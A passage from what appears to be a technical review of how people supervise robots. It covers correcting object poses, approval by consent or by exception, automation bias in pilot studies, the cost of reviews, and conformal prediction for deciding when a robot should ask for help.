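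Someone has to build each template in advance. Director's library covered competition objects such as the door handle, valve and drill, and simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders. For anything else, the software grouped nearby sensor points and fitted the smallest possible convex shape around each group. Marion and colleagues found it hard to reuse a template's stored knowledge in a different task unless the interface's designer made changes.

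The template for an object with a moving part needs to include the angle of the joint as well as the object's position and rotation. If the template shows a valve with its handle open and the real handle is closed, no change in position or rotation will make them match.

### Placing a template by hand, with a hint, or automatically

To place a template entirely by hand, the supervisor sets three numbers for position and three for rotation, usually by dragging arrows and rings around the model. This method works for any object with a model, even when the automatic methods fail, but it is slow.

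A fitting algorithm can do most of this work if a person gives it a good start. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2022), in *Registering Articulated Objects With Human-in-the-loop Corrections*, use a common method called iterative closest point. The supervisor clicks on the object in the point cloud, and the software then works as follows:

1. It puts the model near the click and pairs each point on the model with the nearest point in the cloud.
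2. It finds the rotation and shift that make the sum of the squared distances between the pairs as small as possible, giving distant pairs less weight.
3. It forms new pairs and repeats until the fit stops improving.

The method can stop at a wrong pose. If the model of the hammer starts out on top of the wrench, for example, every small movement may make the fit worse. For each candidate object, Hagenow and colleagues therefore run the method from 25 random starting poses and keep the best result. If the label is wrong, the supervisor can click through to the next most likely object. The first fit takes about 0.9 seconds. If the supervisor then nudges the model, the software refits it from the new pose in about 0.2 seconds.

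Director also used clicks to narrow the search. For the valve, the supervisor clicked two points in the camera image, one on each side of it, and the software fitted the template to the 3D points in that region. The team preferred clicks in the image to clicks in the point cloud because image clicks required less precision. In some tasks, the software could narrow the search based on where the robot should be. When the robot stood on the car's running board, ready to step down, the software looked for the board's edge in a box 1 m by 1 m by 10 cm around the robot's feet. This works only if the robot is standing on the board, which the earlier tasks had to ensure.

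Some of Director's fits usually succeeded without a hint, but the supervisor still checked them because a fit's accuracy is difficult to assess automatically. The supervisor only shifted the detected surfaces by about 1 cm on the first day's rough terrain and on the stairs on both days.

The humanoid interface in *Mixed Reality Teleoperation Assistance for Direct Control of Humanoids* (Penco, Momose and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar check. It overlays a virtual object at the estimated pose, and the supervisor can drag the object until it matches the point cloud. The team estimated the pose from printed square markers, as a temporary substitute for object detection.

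The valve-turning experiment with Director shows where fitting fits in. Its four versions added one kind of help at a time:

| Version | Valve template | Walking goal and arm motion | Sequence of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Set by hand | Started by hand |
| 2 | Placed by hand | Planned from the template | Started by hand |
| 3 | Fitted automatically | Planned from the template | Started by hand |
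| 4 | Fitted automatically | Planned from the template | Run by the task panel |

Versions 2 and 3 differ only in how the template was aligned with the valve, so comparing them isolates the benefit of automatic fitting. In version 2, the supervisor had to align the template before the robot walked to the valve and again after it arrived. The trials ran in random order over three sessions, which makes it less likely that practice explains the time saved. But the same supervisor took part in every trial, and Marion and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the template was aligned in each one.

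### Three experiments with users

Hagenow and colleagues measured accuracy by having 15 people aged 18 to 22 register five objects on a board (three valves, an emergency-stop button and a handle), chosen to resemble equipment on the International Space Station. Each person worked with and without automatic fitting. They used on-screen arrows and rings, and also a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and turns in every direction.

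People finished significantly faster with fitting than with manual placement, reported a lower workload and found the system easier to use. All 15 preferred fitting. It did not clearly make the results more or less accurate. All the errors were small, and errors in position and rotation did not differ significantly between the two methods. The average distance between the placed model and the real object was smaller with fitting, but people set the valves' joint angles more accurately by hand, possibly because two of the three valves were fully open or fully closed, which is easy to set manually.

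*Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a virtual reality headset helps people add an object that the robot has missed. Its 56 participants each used both a headset and an ordinary screen. A robot arm faced a toy hammer, a screwdriver and a banana, and the experimenters made it miss one. Participants had to work out which one, choose it from a menu and place it in the virtual scene. They then watched a virtual robot rehearse the grasp before sending the movement to the real one. Everyone did one training trial and three further trials with each display.

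In training, people took an average of 81 seconds to add the object with the headset and 35 seconds with the screen. But they added the same object an average of about three times with the screen, compared with 1.15 times with the headset, and they continued to make more repeat additions with the screen in the later trials. Over those trials, people got faster with the headset but not with the screen. Clear majorities found the headset easier to use and more useful, and would choose it again.

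The headset didn't make placement more accurate, although one participant praised its accuracy. In the training trial, the average error was 5 cm with the headset and 4 cm with the screen, and the tool-room gripper would fail with either. Wozniak and colleagues warn that their measure of distance was imperfect. It compared the centres of boxes drawn around the objects and ignored rotation, which participants couldn't adjust, although many tried. Many also unnecessarily moved objects that the robot had detected, probably because the virtual models didn't look quite like the real objects.

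In the third experiment, people corrected the gripper's pose instead of the object's. *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012) assigned 48 people to four ways of controlling a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot. Each person had ten minutes in each of three scenes: a cluttered table, the same table with fragile vases, and a full shelf.

| What the person did | What the robot did | Mean objects grasped per round |
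|---|---|---|
| Dragged the gripper all the way | Followed in real time | 3.71 |
| Set a series of gripper positions | Moved straight to each one | 3.11 |
| Set only the final grasp | Planned a path around obstacles | 6.19 |
| Chose a suggested grasp and adjusted it if necessary | Suggested grasps and planned the path | 6.13 |

Having the robot plan the path nearly doubled the number of objects people grasped compared with the two more manual methods, and led to fewer serious collisions than dragging the gripper. Workload did not differ significantly. Suggesting grasps as well brought no further gain, and on the shelf people did worse with the suggestions than when they set the grasp themselves. Leeper and colleagues saw some people accept poor suggestions without checking them and others adjust a good suggestion into a bad one. The suggestions also took about three seconds to appear, which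 some people found too long. People mainly needed help moving an unfamiliar arm through clutter, and they could already see roughly where to grasp.

### Object reports in the Subterranean Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge allowed an error of up to 5 m in reported object positions, so supervisors rarely had to make fine adjustments. The difficulty was judging many uncertain detections quickly without wasting reports.

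The software on the robots of CERBERUS, the winning team, drew a box around each suspected object in the camera image and projected rays from the pixels in the box into the robot's 3D map. It took the median of the points where the rays hit the map as the object's position. It treated later sightings close to that point as the same object and averaged their positions. Once confidence in the label was high enough, the robot sent a single report and ignored further sightings, so the supervisor didn't have to review the same object repeatedly.

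Tranzatto and colleagues describe the supervisor's interface at the final. A sound announced each new report, and the screen showed the picture with the box and the label. The supervisor could accept the report, reject it or change the label. An accepted object appeared as a pin on the shared map. Many objects had two pins, a sphere at the position the robot first reported and a cube at the position recalculated after the map had improved. The supervisor could submit or delete either pin, and a submitted pin turned green if it scored and red if it didn't.

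An earlier version of the screen, in *CERBERUS* (2022), also showed where the robot had stood when it saw the object. If the organisers' server rejected a report, the supervisor could submit the object again once the position estimate had improved significantly. A rejection could mean that the label was right but the position was more than 5 m off.

Other teams built similar interfaces. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes a screen where the supervisor could change any detail of a detection and drag markers in the 3D view. In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), each report included a picture, a position and the detector's confidence, and the supervisor could edit the label and position before submitting the report.

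CoSTAR, the team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that built Copilot, redesigned the screen its supervisor used to correct reports, aiming to cut review time from about 90 seconds per report to 15. On the old screen, the supervisor zoomed in on pictures, opened a second program to check the location on the map, and typed a new coordinate for each axis if the location was wrong. The new screen included the map, and the supervisor dragged the object to its new place. It also had a compact list of every report with its confidence level, showed one report at a time across most of the screen, and replaced clicks with keyboard shortcuts.

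A supervisor can review six or seven reports in ten minutes at 90 seconds each, or 40 at 15 seconds each. Kaufmann and colleagues used the time saved to lower the confidence at which the detector reported an object, so the supervisor could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. The team is then less likely to miss an object the detector was unsure about, but more of the reports are false. Kaufmann and colleagues don't say how often a supervisor working at that speed accepts a false report or rejects a correct one.

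### Mistakes the supervisor makes

People misjudge depth on a flat screen. Suppose a 20 cm drill is 2 m from the camera and appears 200 pixels long. A model placed 3 cm too far to one side is off by 30 pixels, which is obvious, but one placed 3 cm too far away only shrinks from 200 pixels to 197, which hardly anyone would notice. A second view from above or from the side shows the depth error as a sideways one. The interface can also limit where objects can be placed. CoSTAR's supervisor dragged objects across a plane, and in the tool room the software could keep every tool on the surface of the bench, so the supervisor would only need to set its position on that surface and one rotation.

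*MRHaD* (2025) notes that people who edit a robot's map on a flat screen also have to convert between the drawing and the real space in their heads. It instead has them edit on site, with a mixed reality headset that draws the map over the real surroundings. For remote supervisors, *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025) compared mixed reality and virtual reality headset displays with plain camera video. Mixed reality, which put the virtual objects on the user's own table, did better than virtual reality, where the table was virtual too.

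An outdated view can mislead supervisors as badly as a flat one. In the PR2 experiment, people had to refresh the 3D view themselves, and some tried to grasp objects that had moved since the last refresh. One participant suggested refreshing the view automatically after every grasp. Continuous tracking helps, but a tracked pose can become less reliable over time if the object moves fast or something blocks the view (*Increasing the Task Flexibility of Heavy-Duty Manipulators Using Visual 6D Pose Estimation*, 2025). The interface should show when the robot last saw each object.

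The software can also undo a correction. Suppose the detector places the drill 40 cm along the bench, and the supervisor corrects this to 43 cm. A second later, the detector runs again and resets the position to 40 cm. Something similar happened in the experiment by Hagenow and colleagues when some participants pulled the model away from the board to see its angle better, and the software refitted it from there. Five of the 15 participants would have preferred to switch refitting off.

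Software can protect corrections by storing them separately from the automatic estimates. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes for training robots, starts each correction from the automatic estimate and saves the result as a new file. From then on it loads the corrected pose, and it never overwrites the original estimate or an earlier correction. In a real room, however, a correction can become outdated, because someone may move the drill. The software can check for this by comparing new detections with the one that the supervisor corrected. If the detector still reports 40 cm, it is repeating its old error, and the drill should stay at 43 cm. If it reports 60 cm, the drill has probably moved, and the interface should drop the correction and notify the supervisor. The software should store and check deletions in the same way. Otherwise, if the supervisor deletes a wrench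 that was really a shadow on the bench, the next scan will add it again.

The software must also decide whether an entry refers to a known object or a new one. *ArtiSG* (2025) learns how doors and drawers open from a person's demonstrations. If the person's hand first makes contact within a set distance of a known handle, the software adds the movement to that handle's record. Otherwise, it creates a new record. In the tool room, the software would list one drill twice if this distance were too small, and would merge the pliers with the screwdriver beside them if it were too large.

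If all five tools appear 3 cm too far left, the camera is probably miscalibrated. Recalibrating it once is better than correcting five tools after every scan, and software that logs corrections can alert the supervisor to the pattern.

### Letting the supervisor be unsure

A supervisor may mark a drill's position by dragging it into place against a sharp point cloud, or from a memory of seeing it on the bench that morning. If the software stores both positions as exact, the robot will treat the remembered one as a measurement. The software can also make the supervisor too confident. In the PR2 experiment, a suggested grasp turned green once the software had checked that the arm could reach it without a collision. People took green to mean that the grasp was good, although the software hadn't checked whether the object would stay in the gripper. One participant explained, "because I trusted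 the grasp planner so much I executed without fully verifying". A label such as "reachable" would have described the check more accurately.

*AVALON* (2026), a system for indoor navigation, stores permissions separately from its record of the building's physical state. A person can decide permissions, such as whether the robot may use a corridor, but the system accepts a change to the physical record only when the robot has evidence from the place itself. In the tool room, the supervisor could put the hammer off limits just by saying so, but if they gave the drill's position from memory, the robot would only use it to decide where to look first.

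In *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) built three interfaces for telling a robot where objects might be. In their scenario, a robot has to put an umbrella in a colleague's bag without knowing where either is. With the "precision" interface, people click on possible places and set the probability of each with a slider. With "paint", they colour the map, more brightly where the object is more likely to be. With "rank", they click on places and put them in order.

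Twenty-eight people from the US Naval Research Laboratory tried all three online. They learned three possible places for each object and how likely each place was, and had to convey this to the robot.

| Measure | Precision | Paint | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (seconds) | 151.5 | 140.7 | 108.8 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| Errors in the order of places (lower is better) | 1.06 | 2.74 | 1.23 |
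| Steps the simulated robot needed | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

Ranking was significantly faster and easier to use than setting probabilities, and about as accurate. Painting was significantly less accurate than either. In simulations, the robot needed more steps on average with rankings, but the number of steps did not differ significantly between any two interfaces.

Porfirio and colleagues report little evidence that exact probabilities matter for such tasks. However, their simulated robot simply tried places from likeliest to least likely, so it couldn't benefit from exact values. A planner that also considers distance could use them. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the drill is in the van and a 45% chance that it is in a drawer. Checking the van takes ten minutes and checking the drawer takes one. Going to the van first takes 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 10.45 minutes on average, while going to the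 drawer first takes 1 + 0.55 × 10 = 6.5. A robot given only the ranking would go to the van first. A reasonable design would ask for a ranking by default and offer sliders when the places are far apart.

These interfaces deal with uncertainty about which room or surface to search. When the supervisor knows which bench an object is on but not exactly where, a rough "about here" mark would be enough, as long as the robot scans the area again before planning a grasp.

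## Granting or forbidding an action before the robot takes it

A robot with a valid task and a correct world model can still choose a bad movement, or a good one at the wrong time. If the robot needs permission to act, a supervisor can block such a movement before it starts. How much this helps depends on what each permission covers, what the robot does while it waits, and whether the supervisor can tell a bad proposal from a good one.

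### Forms of permission

| Form | What the supervisor decides | Tool-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | Whether one movement may go ahead | "Reach for the drill along this path" |
| Per task | Whether the robot may do everything that one task involves | "Put the drill on its shelf" |
| Per class of action | Whether the robot may do a certain kind of thing without asking | "Pick up any tool that lies alone on the bench" |
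| Standing limit | What stays off limits whatever the task | "Keep out of the doorway" or "Don't move the arm between 12:00 and 13:00" |

A robot with broader permissions asks the supervisor fewer questions. If returning a tool takes two tasks of two actions each, returning the five tools on the bench takes 20 questions when the robot asks about every action, 10 when it asks about every task, and one when it asks about the whole class. But a supervisor who answers only that one question sees none of the individual grasps.

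Approval for a task should lapse when the situation changes. If a supervisor approves "pick up the drill" and a colleague then puts a glass jar next to it, the supervisor has not agreed to a grasp beside a jar. The software can store the scene the supervisor based the approval on, and request approval again if the drill has moved by more than the gripper's tolerance or a new object has appeared near the path.

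Permission for a class of actions only works if software can test whether an action belongs to it, so a class can be defined as "grasps with nothing else within 10 cm" but not as "careful grasps". It is also safer to set one rule for a chain of linked tasks than to tune each task separately. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force experiments in which people assigned new jobs to simulated drones and then rerouted the drones to do them. People finished both steps faster when the two had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a heavier workload found further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. In the tool room, a supervisor who has to approve every placement but no grasps may wait to be asked about a grasp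 that the robot has already made.

Standing limits belong in the software that plans and executes motions, where they apply to the whole arm and to whatever the gripper is carrying. For time limits, the software should check when a task will end as well as when it starts, because a five-minute task that begins at 11:58 breaks a ban that starts at noon. Clicking "accept" should not override a limit. If the proposed path for a grasp crosses a forbidden doorway, the supervisor should have to lift the ban explicitly, because they may accept the grasp without noticing the doorway.

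### When nobody answers

Under approval by consent, the robot waits for a yes and does not act without one. This is usually the safer default, but waiting can be risky if the robot is holding a hammer above the bench. The robot should therefore ask before it lifts the hammer, or move to a posture it can hold indefinitely before asking. MIT's humanoid similarly finished its walk and stood balancing when its link dropped.

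Under approval by exception, the robot goes ahead unless someone vetoes the action in time. The software has to distinguish a supervisor who has looked at the proposal and raised no objection from one who has left the room, which a timer can't do. The software can at least delay the countdown until the supervisor's screen confirms that it has displayed the proposal, and cancel the countdown if the link drops. Silence should never count as permission for an action that the robot can't undo, such as throwing something away, whether or not the law requires a person to stay in control.

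An unanswered request also goes out of date. If the supervisor returns after ten minutes and clicks "accept", the robot should scan the bench again before it moves. While waiting for an answer, it can repeat the request by another channel, such as a sound, or do tasks that need no permission, provided these don't disturb the objects in the pending proposal.

### Consent and exception, step by step

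On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation (1978), consent is level 5 and exception is level 6. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person.

Director shows how consent works in practice. Two of its seven tasks for picking up a drill are approvals, which its designers call user prompts. The first comes once the software has fitted the drill template:

1. A prompt appears with the buttons "accept" and "reject", and the queue waits.
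2. The supervisor compares the template with the sensor data. If the template is slightly off, the supervisor drags it into place while the prompt is still open.
3. "Accept" completes the prompt, and the next task plans the arm's reach from the corrected pose. "Reject" raises an error, which pauses the queue.
4. A second prompt asks about the planned motion, which Director can animate on a model of the robot. Only after another "accept" does the software send the plan to the robot.

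The prompt is more useful than a simple yes or no because the supervisor can also move the template. Marion and colleagues point out that this lets the supervisor adjust an input without first interrupting the sequence. If the supervisor could only accept or reject, correcting a template that was 1 cm off would mean rejecting it, repairing it elsewhere and restarting the queue, so the supervisor might well accept it as it was.

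The team relied on the supervisor to spot collisions by eye before approving a motion. It had taken collision checking out of the planner because planning arm motions around obstacles took between 10 and 60 seconds and sometimes gave awkward results, and because collisions were rare in the competition's manipulation tasks. The planner had already ruled out postures that would make the robot lose its balance. The preview showed the intended motion but not what would happen if a foot or hand met something unexpected. The team had a simulator for previewing a walk, but it ran at less than a tenth of real speed, so a 30-second walk would have taken more than five minutes to preview.

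For exception, the group with automatic firing in the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell gives a clear example:

1. The software checked its conditions for firing: the drone had to be at the designated target, armed and inside the permitted time window.
2. Up to 30 seconds before the action, a box appeared beside that drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing.
3. The software went ahead unless the supervisor used the box to veto the action.

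The supervisor has half a minute to notice the box, remember whether the target is still valid, and forbid the shot if it is not, while three other drones may also need attention. If the supervisor misses the box, the drone fires, whereas a drone that needed consent would not.

### Experiments that compare the two

Heath Ruff and colleagues tested both methods in 2002 with people who supervised up to four simulated vehicles in a search for targets. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), people performed clearly better with consent than with either manual control or exception. Cummings and Mitchell add that consent also gave the best situation awareness in that study, but that the same group's 2004 follow-up found no difference.

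The MIT experiment, reported more fully in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), seems to point the other way. The exception group had the best average score, though its lead was significant only over the group that received recommendations, and only in the busier sessions. Its drones also spent the least time waiting for human attention. Observers rated its members highest on awareness of the current situation, but no better than the others at anticipating what would come next.

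The exception group answered questions in the chat window about as slowly as the people working from a plain table, and more slowly than the other two groups, which suggests that its members had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think that they had to work harder to keep track of events because they no longer fired the weapons themselves.

During each session, headquarters also withdrew some targets with a red message and a sound. Participants, or the software acting for them, still destroyed eight withdrawn targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. The exception group had more of these errors than the groups with a timeline or recommendations. Cummings and Mitchell read this as a possible case of automation bias, in which people fail to look for evidence against what the computer recommends. However, the difference was far from statistically significant, and the group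 with the plain table also had more errors than those two groups. Its members fired every weapon themselves, so complacency about automatic firing can't explain their errors. Overload or a missed message could explain them, and perhaps some of the exception group's errors too.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. MIT's closest equivalent to consent was the group given recommendations, but these concerned the schedule, and people still armed and fired by hand. No group had software that proposed each shot and waited for approval. The low scores of that small group are therefore better evidence about that particular aid than about consent in general.

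Deadlines also favoured exception. A drone that missed its time window lost the target, so an unanswered request would have lost points even when the proposal was sound. The better choice also depends on how much time an error wastes. Suppose the tool-room supervisor is away for one minute, 5% of the robot's proposals are wrong and each error wastes 10 minutes. Under consent, the robot loses 60 seconds. Under exception, it loses an average of 30 seconds (5% of 600) because nobody is there to veto bad proposals. Consent is better if an error wastes more than 20 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell reach a similar conclusion from their results, that exception may be unacceptable for releasing weapons but suitable for reconnaissance.

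### What people miss when they approve

Both methods depend on a supervisor who can recognise a bad proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, each of whom flew eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent clearances, such as an instruction to descend to a given altitude, which the aircraft's automation proposed to carry out. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

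An earlier paper on the work, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, something is wrong with the instruction itself. It may break another rule or restriction, or be impossible, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out badly, by doing less or more than the pilot expects, or by doing something undesirable.

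Pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They did worse under time pressure and were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

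Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means an approach from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is merely parallel to the old one, the restrictions still apply. Pilots check that the new runway has been entered but often don't look for missing restrictions. People who monitor automation tend to look for what they expect to see, so they can miss side effects.

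Screen layout also mattered. Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of one error still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A feature meant to save work, which loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, caused another problem. Pilots who used it knew less about their current altitude and were less likely to notice an impossible "descent", apparently because accepting a number with a button did not make them think about it the way typing it had. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working correctly.

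Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the system that handled the clearances. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but hadn't yet seen enough in practice to replace it. In the dissertation behind this work, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that high trust in air traffic control was associated with missed conflicts, but so was low trust in the automation, so distrust alone evidently doesn't make people better at checking.

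Olson reports that a second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both people have much the same picture of the situation. Similarly, two supervisors looking at the same camera view of the drill will tend to make the same mistake. A colleague standing at the bench is a better second check, because they can see things that the camera can't.

Approvals can also fail when the person has plenty of time and the proposal looks reasonable. In a study that Olson cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that had ignored where a storm was heading. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent all errors. An organisation that adds an approval step should therefore expect some errors to get through and find out how many do.

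### What an approval screen must show

These failures suggest what an approval screen should contain. In the tool room, a request to move the drill might look like this:

| What to show | Example on the screen | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and reason | "Put the drill on shelf 2, because you asked for a clear bench", with the drill outlined in the camera picture | Wrong object or misunderstood request |
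| Current state beside the target | "Drill now: bench. After: shelf 2" | Impossible or pointless action |
| Motion preview | An animation of the arm, with "collisions checked, grip not checked" | Bad path, or false confidence in it |
| Side effects | "Will also push the jar 5 cm back" | Automation that does more than expected |
| Changes since the last approval | "New: path now passes over the screwdriver" | A familiar request with one new and dangerous detail |
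| Result of silence | "Robot will wait" or "Starts in 20 seconds" | Confusion between consent and exception |

The interface should show side effects most prominently, because people are least likely to look for them. The software can find many of them automatically, since it already predicts the state of the room after each task to check preconditions. It can compare that prediction with the current state and list every difference that the supervisor didn't request. This works only for effects in the world model. If the software has missed the jar, neither the preview nor the list will show what happens to it, so the live camera picture should stay next to both.

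After the eighth nearly identical grasp, a supervisor will probably click "accept" without reading. Highlighting the one line that differs from the previous request gives them something to check. When a new scan shifts the planned path by only a few millimetres, the software shouldn't ask again. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment on supervising several vehicles in which a planner that revised its plans too rapidly raised people's workload and made the whole system perform worse.

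Olson recommends graphics over numbers when a person has to combine several values, such as height, speed and distance. For example, a path drawn past a jar is easier to judge than a list of joint angles. Olson also wants automation to show what it is doing and why, and to announce its next actions, because intervening afterwards may be difficult.

Designers should give the reject button as much thought as the accept button. Olson cites a survey of pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from difficulty reprogramming it, and the rest from difficulty taking manual control. If a rejection only stops the robot, a busy supervisor has a reason to accept a doubtful plan. A better interface offers a few likely corrections after a rejection, such as "wrong object", "different grasp" or "not now", and passes the choice to the planner so that it doesn't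 propose the same thing again. Buttons should also be hard to press by accident, and even where people select objects by looking at them, they should confirm approval with a separate button press.

### When a review is worth its time

Every question uses the supervisor's time and usually makes the robot wait. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which people took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent the time checking suggestions from an aid that they knew to be imperfect. A designer can estimate whether such checking pays. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor catches, *L* the time lost to each error and *r* the time that one review takes. The average gain per proposal is:

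- gain = *e* × *c* × *L* − *r*

Suppose each review takes 20 seconds and each error costs 10 minutes, or 600 seconds.

| Proposals that are wrong | Errors caught | Time saved per proposal | Gain after a 20-second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 24 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 2% | 80% | 9.6 seconds | −10.4 seconds |
| 5% | 60% | 18 seconds | −2 seconds |

The review is worthwhile only in the first case, and only by a small margin. If the supervisor catches 80% of errors, the review breaks even when about 4.2% of proposals are wrong. If 5% of proposals are wrong, it breaks even when the supervisor catches two thirds of the errors. Few teams know what share of errors their supervisors catch, but a team can measure it by planting errors in a test.

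Supervisors also reject good proposals. If they wrongly reject a share *f* of the sound ones, and each of these rejections costs a time *w* for making a new plan, the gain becomes:

- gain = *e* × *c* × *L* − *r* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *w*

If the supervisor rejects 4% of sound proposals and each new plan takes two minutes, wrong rejections add 0.95 × 0.04 × 120, or about 4.6 seconds per proposal, which turns the 4-second gain in the first row into a small loss. Correct rejections take time too. If the robot needs the same two minutes to replace a bad plan, catching an error saves eight minutes instead of ten. The saving per proposal then falls from 24 seconds to 19.2, and the review takes more time than it saves even without any wrong rejections.

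Review can save time even when errors are rare, if each error wastes enough time. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and the supervisor catches 80% of errors, a 20-second review saves time overall once an error wastes more than about seven hours. Errors that waste more time also justify slower reviews. For example, a 10-second glance might catch half of the errors, while the full 20-second review catches 80%. If 5% of proposals are wrong and each error wastes 10 minutes, the glance saves a net 5 seconds per proposal and the full review saves 4. If each error wastes an hour, the glance saves 80 seconds and the full review saves 124.

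People have to approve a Mars rover's movements before the commands are uploaded, because radio signals take minutes to arrive and nobody on Earth can veto a movement as it begins. Nobody can go and free a rover that gets stuck, either. In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, choose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover, using images and terrain data from orbit. According to NASA, engineers first ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. People also reviewed the route and made minor changes. In one of these, according to Anthropic, the rover's drivers divided part of the route more finely because pictures from the ground, which the model hadn't received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. These checks probably added more than a second look at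 the same orbital images would have, because the reviewers had evidence that the model lacked and the simulation tested details that no person could have checked by eye.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

A robot can ask for approval only when it doubts an action. If a review takes 20 seconds, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and an error wastes 10 minutes, then by the formula, asking saves time on average when the chance that the proposed action is wrong exceeds 4.2%.

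Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals are wrong, and that the software flags 20 of the 100 as doubtful, including 4 of the 5 bad ones. Reviewing all 100 gives a net gain of 400 seconds. Reviewing only the 20 flagged ones takes 400 seconds and saves 4 × 0.8 × 600 = 1,920 seconds, for a net gain of 1,520 seconds, nearly four times as much. One bad proposal goes through without review, so this arrangement suits errors that the robot can repair.

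This requires a reliable measure of the robot's uncertainty. A language model that plans for a robot can assign a probability to each option, but the options it rates at 90% may not be right nine times out of ten. KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addresses this with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. In one of their examples, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one.

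The method works in two stages. To prepare it, people collect example situations and record the correct action for each:

1. In each example, the language model proposes several actions as a multiple-choice list, with an extra option for "none of these", and gives each a probability.
2. The software calculates a score for the example: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
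3. The designers choose an acceptable risk, such as 10%. With 99 examples, the software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.75.

In use, the robot keeps every option with a score of 0.75 or less, meaning a probability of at least 25%. If one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks. For the instruction "put the wrench away", a model might give shelf 2 a probability of 55%, shelf 3 30% and the drawer 15%. Two shelves remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If shelf 2 had a probability of 85%, it would be the only option left, and the robot would go ahead.

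If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the correct action is among the options the robot kept. This guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the model's probabilities are, but with a poor model the robot keeps more options and so asks more often.

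In a ten-step plan, a robot with an independent 90% chance of keeping the right option at each step would keep it at every step only about 35% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all requests, including those where the robot asks for help, so the robot may be right less than 90% of the time when it acts alone. If it asks for help with half of its requests and all the misses fall in the other half, as many as one in five of its unreviewed actions could be wrong. The robot can also meet the 90% average while doing badly on rare requests, which may be the dangerous ones. A robot that keeps the right option in 94% of ordinary requests and 20% of rare ones still reaches 90% overall if the rare ones make up 5% of the total.

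KnowNo also assumes that the supervisor answers correctly, which the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often failed to do. It covers only the choice of action, so the robot can still fail after choosing correctly if the world model has the drill in the wrong place or the gripper drops it. *Probabilistically Correct Language-Based Multi-Robot Planning Using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2025) extends the approach to teams in which each robot acts when it is certain enough and otherwise seeks help, but its success rates also assume that the robots can carry out their plans.

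The requirement that new situations resemble the old ones is the hardest to meet over months of use, because tools, rooms and people's preferences change. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots that learn movements from a person. Its method, ConformalDAgger, updates the robot's uncertainty estimate during operation, using whatever corrections the person gives. In simulation and on a real arm, when the person began to do the task differently, the robot detected its increased uncertainty, asked for more help than robots using earlier methods, and learned the new behaviour sooner. However, this adjustment depends on feedback, and a supervisor who is never asked, or who approves everything without looking, gives the robot nothing reliable to learn from. The robot should therefore also request a review of some actions for which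 its uncertainty is low.

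## Starting, pausing, stopping and taking over

If an approved movement starts to go wrong, the supervisor has to halt the robot and may have to drive it by hand until it can work alone again. Stopping, taking over and resuming can each cause harm. For example, a robot may stop in a posture it can't hold, or resume with a plan made before the room changed.

### Pause, controlled stop, emergency stop and cancelled mission

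A halt affects both the motors and the task list. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the motors:

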